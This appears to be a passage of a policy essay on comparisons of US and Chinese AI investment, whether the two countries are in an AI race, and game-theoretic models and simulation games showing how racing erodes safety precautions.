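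The investment shares also leave out acquisitions, which came to about 214 billion dollars worldwide in 2025, according to Stanford. Counting them lowers China's share, perhaps partly because China restricts foreign investment. CSET estimated that acquisitions outside China may have been worth more than venture capital there between 2015 and 2019. But an acquisition mostly pays a company's previous owners and may add nothing to its research budget. Some similar deals also aren't classed as acquisitions. In July 2025, for example, Google hired key staff from the startup Windsurf and paid 2.4 billion dollars to license its technology, without buying the company.

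Cross-border investment matters less for the comparison. CSET found disclosed Chinese investors in only 2% of investments in American AI companies in 2019, down from 5% in 2016. It saw no sign that these investors favoured companies with military uses. However, it could not count investors who stayed anonymous or worked through foreign subsidiaries.

### Guidance funds

The strongest reason to think that private investment data understate China's effort is its use of guidance funds, which the state sets up to steer money into chosen industries. Stanford cites an estimate that these funds invested $912 billion across all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion in AI companies. The AI portion alone is more than the $131.8 billion of private investment that Chinese AI companies received between 2013 and 2025. Adding it to that private total would reduce the American lead for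 2013–2025 from nearly 6 to 1 to about 2.4 to 1.

That sum probably overstates China's investment. When a guidance fund joins private investors in a funding round, a database may already have counted the whole round as private investment, so the sum may count the fund's money twice. PitchBook recorded more than 140 Chinese AI deals with government-linked investors in 2025. The 184 billion dollars also includes everything the funds put into AI companies, regardless of how the companies spent it.

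*Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019), another CSET study, explains why announced totals for guidance funds are unreliable. A government agency typically puts in a small amount and asks state-owned companies, banks and private investors for much more, but that money often never arrives. Most funds also plan to spend their capital over up to ten years, so a headline figure is not an annual budget. Fund managers gain little if a startup succeeds and are held responsible if it fails, so they tend to choose established companies or projects such as industrial parks.

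Acharya and Arnold then made a rough estimate of how much Chinese guidance funds spent on AI in 2018. They found 48 funds that seemed to invest in AI or other advanced technology, with combined targets of 628 billion dollars. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of their targets, so these 48 would have had at most 209 billion dollars. If the funds invested a fifth of that each year, an unusually fast rate, they would have spent about 40 billion dollars in 2018 across all the technologies they covered. Acharya and Arnold estimated that 2 to 8 billion dollars of this went to AI and suspected that even this was too high.

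The 184 billion dollar estimate implies more, about 18 billion a year over the ten years after 2014, when Beijing began to favour guidance funds. The two studies cover different years and probably define AI companies differently, so they don't strictly conflict. But the same caution applies to newer announcements, such as China's in March 2025 of a 138 billion dollar state venture fund for AI and other technologies.

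### Government research money

Acharya and Arnold's study was mainly about the Chinese government's direct spending on AI research and development. In July 2018, VeraLinn Jamieson, an American Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China was 12 billion dollars in 2017 and would reach at least 70 billion by 2020. She did not say that this was government money or that it was for research. Commentators nevertheless compared the 70 billion with the roughly 4 billion dollars that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research in 2020, which made the Chinese government appear to be outspending the American government many times over.

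China's published budget has no line for AI, so Acharya and Arnold estimated what share of each kind of research was about AI. For basic research, they used grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. AI projects received 3.1% of the money based on a keyword search and 1.2% based on the foundation's own categories. For applied research and development, they read calls for proposals covering 594 projects. Only 22 met a strict standard for AI, and 85 met a loose one that included robotics and "smart" infrastructure. The defence estimate involved the most guesswork. They assumed that all the science spending the finance ministry had not itemised was military and that 60% of it was for research, then applied a similar range of AI shares.

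| Chinese public research, 2018 | Total (billion yuan) | Assumed AI share | AI spending ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.1–0.3 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 1.6–5.4 |
| Defence | up to 185 | 1–10% | 0.3–2.7 |
| All | – | – | 2.0–8.4 |

Researchers estimated that the Chinese government had probably spent a few billion dollars on AI, and at most close to 10 billion. They had only low to moderate confidence in this estimate, but were more confident that spending had not reached tens of billions. The American government planned to spend about 5 billion in 2020, including defence, so the two governments' spending was of the same order of magnitude.

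Later work is consistent with a Chinese lead in public funding for AI. CSET researchers examined more than 18,300 Chinese military contracts and found that China's armed forces might be spending as much on AI as the US military, or more, the South China Morning Post reported. Recorded Future, an American security company, judged in *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* that Chinese government funding for AI probably exceeded American federal and state funding in early 2025. Stanford HAI counted only about 20.4 billion dollars of American public contracts and grants for AI from 2013 to 2024.

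Even a large Chinese lead in public money would not make up for the gap in private investment. American companies received 273 billion dollars more private investment than Chinese ones in 2025. China's public spending on science and technology, across all fields and levels of government, was 121 billion dollars in 2018. That budget has grown since, but AI would have to take an implausibly large share of it to cover the difference.

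### A 23-to-1 gap in money, a small gap in models

In March 2026, American models were only slightly better than Chinese ones, a much smaller lead than the difference in investment would suggest. Stanford put the best Chinese model 2.7% behind the best American one, which was Anthropic's. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives the gap in May 2023 as between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. Quartz reported that DeepSeek's R1 model briefly drew level in February 2025 and that the lead had changed since then.

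CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* takes the 2.7% gap from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. The top models had ratings near 1,500 in early 2026, so a 2.7% gap was about 40 points. At that gap, voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, which is a small but real advantage. The older gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 points match results that Stanford published in 2025 for exam-style tests of knowledge and programming, so the "collapse" from 31.6 to 2.7 probably compares two different kinds of score. Votes on single answers are also a weak guide to performance on long, difficult tasks, where a stronger model has more room to show its advantage.

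Chinese developers were still close behind in the autumn. China Money Network described Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot, as approaching the top American systems. It also reported that Chinese models accounted for more than half of "token traffic" (tokens are the fragments of text that models process), up from 1.2% in 2024. That figure presumably comes from a marketplace that offers many developers' models, since nobody can measure all use worldwide.

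American businesses, however, spent very little on Chinese models. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reported on a September survey of nearly 400 American business decision-makers for Menlo Ventures, a venture firm that has invested in Anthropic. Open models, which anyone may download and run, made up only 4% of American companies' spending on models. Chinese developers received 89% of that spending on open models, including 61% for Moonshot's Kimi alone, so their share of all spending on models was less than 4%. Open models accounted for 19% of use, measured in tokens. They cost about $0.13 per million tokens, against $0.70 for closed models, and companies were evidently willing to pay far more for the leading American models.

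American investment shows most clearly in computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15%. Its list covered only 10 to 20% of the world total, and the estimate predates most of the spending described above. Whale Alert's *Stanford HAI 2026* (2026) cites the AI Index's count of 5,427 American data centres, but this is a weaker measure of computing power, since a data centre can be a single room or a campus that uses as much electricity as a city. More computing power lets a company run more experiments, train larger models and serve more customers. American restrictions on chip exports also limit how much computing power Chinese companies can buy, even when they have the money.

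Several things could explain why a large gap in money produced a small gap in models. Much of the American money pays for serving customers, which raises a company's revenue more than it improves its best model. A developer that follows others can copy published methods and skip the experiments that failed. Some of the Chinese effort also never appeared in venture data. DeepSeek did the most to change opinions of Chinese AI, but it had hardly figured in China's investment share because the hedge fund High-Flyer paid for its early work. The United States still released more leading models in 2025, 50 to China's 30 by Stanford's count, but that ratio is far smaller than the 23 to 1 ratio in investment.

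### What an investment share can support

A country's share of private investment is good evidence of where investors expect to make money and can collect it. A very large gap, such as the one in 2025, also shows which country's companies can more easily pay for computing power and staff, because the gap appears under every definition and database tried above. A ten-point lead like China's in 2017 does not appear under all of them, so it can't establish even which country raised more money.

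Investment shares leave out most corporate spending and much state spending, so they are not a reliable measure of a country's total effort. They also do not measure technical ability, as the model comparisons show. Comparing dollar amounts assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of research in both countries, but salaries and prices differ.

Using the share as a forecast is even riskier, and the 2017 figures can now be checked against what happened. Menlo's survey lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the main suppliers of AI models to American businesses, and Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba as the main Chinese suppliers of open models. None of the seven raised startup funding in 2017. Google and Alibaba were already listed companies, OpenAI was funded by donations, and the other four did not yet exist.

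## Are the United States and China in an AI race?

Whether the United States and China are in an AI race depends on what their governments and companies want as well as what they spend. It also depends on whether "race" means competition for customers, military competition, or a contest to build AGI first. By late 2026, the two countries were clearly competing for customers. They were also competing militarily, but not in an all-out arms race. Many influential Americans believed in a contest to build AGI first, but there was little sign that the Chinese government had joined it.

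American and Chinese companies offer rival models, chips and cloud services. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' best models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. In September 2026, days before a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents, Alibaba announced what it called China's most powerful AI chip. According to Chan Ho-Him (2026), in *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans*, it also planned to train a model with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. Its largest model at the time had 2.4 trillion. But much of the commercial pressure comes from inside each country. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete mainly with one another for American business customers, who spend very little on Chinese models.

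In an arms race, each state builds up its forces in response to the other. American conduct partly fits this description. In 2019 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, cited China's ambitions when he urged technology companies to work with the military. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about 800 million dollars in 2021 to 1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, though that was only about 0.2% of its total request. China's armed forces may spend as much, judging by the contracts that CSET examined. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) describes a boom in defence and "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

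However, the two governments don't behave as the nuclear powers did in the Cold War. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI development lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also note that the United States has let Nvidia ship its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that believed it was in an all-out arms race would be unlikely to allow that.

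A contest to reach AGI first makes sense only if coming first is worth far more than coming second. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this belief the "dominance doctrine". According to the doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, so the leader improves faster than its rivals and its lead keeps growing. The leader uses its AI to develop new weapons and defences, perhaps including missile defences good enough to make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. It can then disarm or coerce everyone else with little harm to itself. Asia Society objects that AI development has no single finish line and that competitors would copy whatever the leader built, as the Soviet Union did when it ended America's nuclear monopoly after four years.

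### The funding figures and the missile gap

The 2017 funding figures quickly entered this debate. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and former head of Google China, cited the 48% share in his popular book *AI Superpowers* (2018). He wrote that Chinese venture investors had supplied that share in answer to the government's call, but CB Insights had counted the money by the location of the startups, not the investors.

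Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House Armed Services subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Transformer does not say which spending he meant. Private investment can't support the claim, since American companies have raised more than Chinese ones in every year since 2018 for which comparable figures exist. Government spending might, but the public estimates are too rough to establish a three-to-one ratio. Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022.

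Some researchers doubted China's lead from the start. One month after CB Insights published its figures, *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) listed "China is winning the AI arms race" among four common myths. Jeffrey Ding, then at Oxford University, had built an index by estimating each country's share of the world total in four things that AI development needs: chips, data, research and a commercial industry. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data, which would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors for the scores to be equal. Ding called the index a first estimate and said the exact numbers mattered less than their relative size.

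A year later, Ding told Vanian (2019), in *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence*, that reports on China often didn't compare it with other countries. For example, reporters mentioned that China led in AI patents and papers, but not that foreign researchers cited American ones more often. They also wrote about a Chinese database of more than a billion facial images without mentioning that the FBI had one with over 640 million.

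A false alarm about a rival's lead had shaped American policy before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviets could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Politicians and columnists warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By September 1961, analysts using satellite photographs put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25, fewer than the United States had. The Kennedy administration still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

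The comparison fits the funding claim fairly well. In both cases, people took an uncertain figure as proof that a rival was ahead and kept using it after better evidence was available, and some of them stood to gain. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology industry's lobbying to earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

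The comparison with the missile gap fits less well in other ways. The 48% share probably had much less influence than the missile estimates, since American alarm in 2017 came mainly from the State Council's plan. China's position in AI is also much stronger than the Soviet position in missiles was in 1961, as the small gap between the two countries' best models shows. Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because missiles can be counted. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot easily be counted and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise, so an exaggerated estimate could go uncorrected for longer.

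### What American officials mean by winning

The clearest official call for a race to AGI came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

Some members of the Biden administration thought similarly. The government had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to Transformer, senior officials then became more concerned about AGI, and the restrictions became part of a strategy to stop China from developing it first. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's senior staff "came back to China".

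The Trump administration talks about the race more openly, but often means a contest for market share rather than a race to AGI. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the cover of the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, reads "Winning the Race". The plan's first line describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. Yet Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the administration's most senior AI official, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack", which includes American chips, software and models.

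These two aims lead to opposite policies on chips. If the goal is to reach AGI first, selling chips to China helps a competitor. But if the goal is for the world to depend on American technology, refusing to sell them gives Chinese companies a reason to make their own. Phenomenal World describes how national security experts objected in 2025 when the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. The later H200 sales raised the same disagreement, in which both sides said they wanted to beat China.

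### What Chinese plans aim at

China's leaders also see AI as an international competition. In its 2017 plan, the State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said that China should seize the initiative. Ding, who found that Chinese officials used American strategy as a reference point, thought it reasonable to suppose that they saw a two-country competition "to some extent". Two professors who had advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol a "Sputnik moment".

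The Chinese plans, however, have had mainly economic aims. Ding concluded in 2018 that economic benefit was the primary, immediate reason for developing AI, and the government's more recent AI+ Initiative is meant to spread AI through existing industries. According to Transformer, the initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which benefited countries through widespread use. In his April 2026 testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan said Chinese policymakers were trying to use AI as a general-purpose technology, not to achieve AGI. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that officials want to be able to monitor and steer this use at every level of the economy.

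In spring 2023 China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making group, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an essay from early 2025 written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, says that an article in the party newspaper People's Daily then explained the term as AI that can do several kinds of task. According to the essay, the industry ministry later listed it as a funding area alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips each, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

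In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a larger sum, 1 trillion yuan over five years, or about 28 billion dollars a year. The money was to support the whole AI industry, including chips, robotics and new materials, and not only AGI. ChinaTalk compared it with Stargate, an American data centre project that planned to spend about 100 billion dollars a year. It also noted that China had added an estimated 1 million AI chips in 2024 but spread them over many small clusters, which suggests that a shortage of chips was not the only reason China had no giant clusters.

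ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the better case, especially on government policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and wrote that most influential policy advisers did not expect AGI soon. In their view, the race to AGI was between American companies.

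CSET researchers agree that China is ahead in spreading AI through its society, but argue that it has not given up its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI. They say the government supports several approaches, including large language models, software modelled on the brain, and "embodied" AI that learns by acting in the physical world. Many leading Chinese scientists consider embodied AI the most likely route to AGI, so putting robots in factories could both spread AI and help China pursue AGI.

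This is good evidence that the Chinese state wants AGI, or at least wants to be ready for it. It is weaker evidence of a race, because a government can pay for long-term research without believing that the first country to succeed will dominate the rest. Public plans aren't conclusive, since a government might hide its aims to avoid alarming its rival. But an all-out effort would need enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than a change of policy.

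### Who promoted the idea of a race

Ó hÉigeartaigh and his Cambridge colleague Stephen Cave argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race can help to create one. If people in one country believe that the other is racing, they have a reason to hurry and to share less, and their haste gives the other country grounds for the same fear. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore considered the language risky even if no race was under way. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026) collects essays by diplomats, academics and others that criticise the comparison with an arms race. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors worry less about whether the comparison is accurate than about whether it will become self-fulfilling.

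Some evidence supports this effect, but most of it is indirect. After the Action Plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. American export controls also gave Chinese companies a strong reason to design their own chips, as Alibaba has done. But Beijing had launched a large state fund for semiconductors in 2014, well before the controls and before most American talk of an AI race, so the controls probably sped up an existing effort.

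Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He concluded that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as Rendall and colleagues quote him. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he called it plausible that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. But he called the claim that China was already competing for that advantage a fiction.

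*When the Chips Are Down*, a study published in April 2026 by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces how technology companies and investors used the idea of a race to argue for policies such as export controls, military contracts and lighter regulation. Transformer's article, by one of the co-authors, draws on the study and follows the argument through advertisements, policy papers, testimony, lobbying and government appointments.

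In the earliest case, according to the New Yorker, OpenAI's co-founder Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars from the government to match it. One official later decided this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as face recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 a website paid for by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill to require safety tests, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Action Plan and invoked it in every policy proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

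These examples show that companies cited the race when asking for things they wanted anyway. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* also argues that the idea of an arms race wins American AI companies government support. But a self-interested argument can still be correct, and a history of public statements can't show how far lobbying changed government decisions. The companies also wanted different things. Anthropic called for tighter export controls, arguing that China might otherwise overtake the United States, while Nvidia said that America would win by selling its technology to the world. Transformer's account has a possible conflict of interest too. It discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funded research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's policy.

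### Signs of a Chinese interest in superintelligence

For ChinaTalk to change its verdict, the government or major investors would have to concentrate resources on a large scale and change their tone in public. By late 2026 the tone had changed, most clearly among companies. In early 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's ultimate goal. In September 2026 he said that machine thinking could one day be 1,000 times greater than human thinking, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026).

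Other Chinese developers were discussing AI that improves itself, which is the first step in the dominance doctrine. The model developer Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies were coming to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Companies can also work on self-improving AI just because it makes research cheaper, so these statements do not prove that they are racing the United States.

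The state's language changed less. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government said that China would "explore development paths" for general AI, which does not suggest an emergency programme. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an article warning that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion", a rapid cycle of self-improvement, and threaten human survival. The China scholar Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article suggests that some people close to the leadership take superintelligence seriously as a danger, but it called for neither a race nor a slowdown.

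Resources had also become more concentrated, but in private companies. DeepSeek, whose founder has said its goal is AGI, was close to completing its $15 billion funding round in October. Transformer found no concerted move by the government to centralise computing power, and Rendall and colleagues concluded the same month that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Alibaba plans to build a large amount of computing capacity, but not especially quickly. It expects to have more than 20 gigawatts by 2032, whereas SpaceX, which had about 1.4 gigawatts for AI in mid-2026, aims to pass 10 gigawatts in 2027.

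## Does racing make AI more dangerous?

Racing probably does make AI more dangerous, because it gives developers a reason to take less care. How much more dangerous depends on how close the rivals are, how much each would mind losing, and how much time a developer saves by being less careful. Most of the evidence comes from mathematical models and games, with little data from real AI development.

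A developer that tests a model for dangerous abilities and fixes what it finds will release the model later than one that doesn't. If the first to finish gets most of the reward, even a short delay could mean losing it. Part of the harm from an unsafe system would fall on everyone, so a developer that considers only its own losses will take too much risk. All the developers might prefer a slower race, but none gains by slowing down alone.

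A race also leaves less time for safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains this with a simple model in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the developer's "safety range", the level of capability it knows how to handle. Researchers use existing AI systems to extend that range. If racing doubles the speed of development, they have half as long to work with each generation of systems before a more capable one replaces it, so they make less progress on safety at each level of capability. A developer could still stop before leaving its safety range, but racing gives it a reason not to.

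Rendall and colleagues add that racing encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for rivals to work together on safety and for the public to debate the risks. They also warn of a "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several developers can take a risk on everyone's behalf, so the least cautious one decides whether it is taken.

The Manhattan Project shows how a race can affect such decisions. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and urged the government to delay. His colleagues calculated that this was very unlikely, but some worried until after the first test. Fear of a German bomb had driven the haste, but the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Rendall and colleagues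 think that officials in an AI race might similarly accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI rather than fall behind.

### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to a maximum *μ*. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

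A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 1 − *e* if a rival does, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions, which matters little if capabilities range from 0 to 10 but a lot if they range from 0 to 1.

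Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They found a different equilibrium for each of three assumptions about what the teams know.

In the **no-information** case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own, so all choose the same level of safety. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *es* more than letting an equally safe rival win, so the team gains *εes*/*μ*. But it would win one race in *n* anyway, and its AI is now riskier in those races, so it loses *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose that level of safety, or complete safety if that number is above 1.

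When information is private, each team knows only its own capability and chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a limit of 1. More capable teams are more careful because they expect to win anyway.

With **public information**, every team knows every team's capability, and the leader's choice of safety level, *s*, depends on its advantage over the second team, *Δ*. To win, the second team would have to set its safety *Δ* lower than the leader's, for an expected payoff of *s* − *Δ*. If it let the leader win, its expected payoff would be (1 − *e*)*s*. The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or complete safety if its advantage is larger than *e*.

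### A race between two teams

Suppose that *μ* is 2 and two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1. At the maximum enmity of 1, both choose complete safety if they have no information. With private information, the stronger team chooses a safety of 0.75 and the weaker one 0.5. The stronger team wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. With public information, the stronger team chooses a safety of only 0.5, because that is the size of its lead in capability, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

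At an enmity of 0.25, the stronger team wins with complete safety in all three cases. With public information, the weaker team could still win by cutting its safety to 0.5, but its expected payoff would then be 0.5, compared with 0.75 if it let its rival win safely.

The next table applies the formulas to all possible pairs of capabilities and gives the average chance of disaster.

| Maximum capability (*μ*) | Enmity (*e*) | No information | Private information | Public information |
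|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0% | 13% | 12% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger unless it is already zero. The danger grows when skill matters less, and usually when there are more competitors. With five teams instead of two, the figure in the first row rises from 0% to 60%. Nobody has measured enmity or the importance of skill in AI development, so these percentages only show whether each factor raises or lowers the danger.

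### Why knowing more can raise the danger

In the first row, the danger rises with each step from no information to public information. A team with no information can't tell whether skimping on safety would change the result. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take that risk. If everyone knows that two teams are close, the leader has to skimp on safety too to stay in front.

With private information, the winner takes large risks only if its own capability is low, which means that every team's capability is low. With public information, the winner takes large risks if the top two teams are close in capability, which remains fairly common even when skill matters a lot. If *μ* is 4 and enmity is 1, the chance of disaster is 8% with private information and 23% with public information.

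At low enmity, however, public information is safer than private. The danger of public information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model, using a number they call decisiveness to set how reliably a higher score wins. A team that is 0.1 ahead wins 52% of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65% at 6 and 99% at 50. In their main simulation, with high enmity, public information was more dangerous than private only when decisiveness was above about 6. Below that, cutting corners improved a team's chances too little to be worth the risk.

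They expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as the goal gets closer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast when it would have a bomb and was spending heavily to get one sooner. If AI follows the same path, openness about capabilities could help early on but do harm near the end.

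It's hard to say which case describes AI today. The best American and Chinese models are close in public tests, which is dangerous if a small lead decides the race. But companies have unreleased models that their rivals can't see, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which also models an AI race, assumes that rivals observe a firm's capabilities only after a delay. Either way, the result concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, so it isn't an argument against letting rivals check each other's safety precautions. Such checks could reassure a team that it can be careful without losing the race.

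Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that a race is more dangerous if the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's, for example because both run risky tests. Each side then benefits less from its own caution, and a country that would normally be careful becomes less careful when its rival is careless.

### When regulating a race helps

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, found that regulating a race between AI developers helps only under certain conditions. In their model, developers work through a series of steps towards a large prize. Careless developers move *s* times as fast as careful ones, but risk a setback, with probability *p*, that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy the strategies that bring the largest gains.

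When the prize is close and all developers are careless, they finish *s* times as fast, but each has a probability *p* of losing the gains. Developers as a group are therefore better off being careful when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% if careless developers are one and a half times as fast.

The risk must be much higher before individual developers choose to be careful. Two developers split the prize equally if both are careful or both are careless. If only one is careful, the careless one gets the whole prize. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, carelessness is the better choice until *p* passes 1 − 1/(3*s*), which is 78% in the same example.

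Regulation helps when the risk of a setback is between 33% and 78%, because developers would all gain from being careful but choose not to be. Above 78% they are careful anyway, and below 33% regulation slows down work that is worth the risk. But the model includes only gains and losses to the developers. If a setback also harmed the public, regulation would be worthwhile at a risk much lower than 33%.

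In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021), Han, Lenaerts and colleagues proposed letting developers choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement and penalising only those who sign and then break it. The aim is to avoid regulating where it does harm. In their model, this approach was beneficial at every level of risk when the prize could be won soon.

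Commitments also help in a newer paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which models firms dividing limited resources between speed and safety. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its rivals slow down too. More firms make the race faster and more dangerous. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe while investing billions in AI.

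In the same model, giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer when there are only a few firms, although AGI also arrives sooner. This is a reason for caution about limits on computing power.

### What people do in simulated races

These models assume that developers respond rationally to their incentives. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports how 338 online participants behaved in a simple race played in pairs. Every round, each player chose "Safe", which moved them forward one step, or "Unsafe", which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The player ahead at the end won a large prize. But the more often winners had chosen Unsafe, the more likely they were to lose everything, up to a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

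The data supported neither of the hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about as often at a maximum risk of 90% as at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. When the researchers then searched the data for other patterns, the clearest was that participants copied their rivals. When a pair was level and a participant had just played Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice raised by 80 to 90% the odds that the participant would choose Unsafe next.

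The effect in the paper's title is less certain. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of the two full analyses, and it depended on what the player had done in the previous round. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to the race itself. The risk fell only on the player who took it, unlike the risk of an AI disaster.

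Role-playing games include more of the politics. In Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. The teams choose policies and research projects, some in secret, and a facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

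In games where research was public, the companies almost always ended up racing. They spent much of their time telling governments that safety was important, but neglected it until just before they finished their most advanced systems. Facilitators offered teams the chance to delay releasing such a system in almost every game, but no team delayed over an imminent safety concern. Teams in a few games agreed to slow down before anyone had built such a system. Those games often went better, though at least one team usually cheated. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader, and the risk of such attacks is an argument for cooperation.

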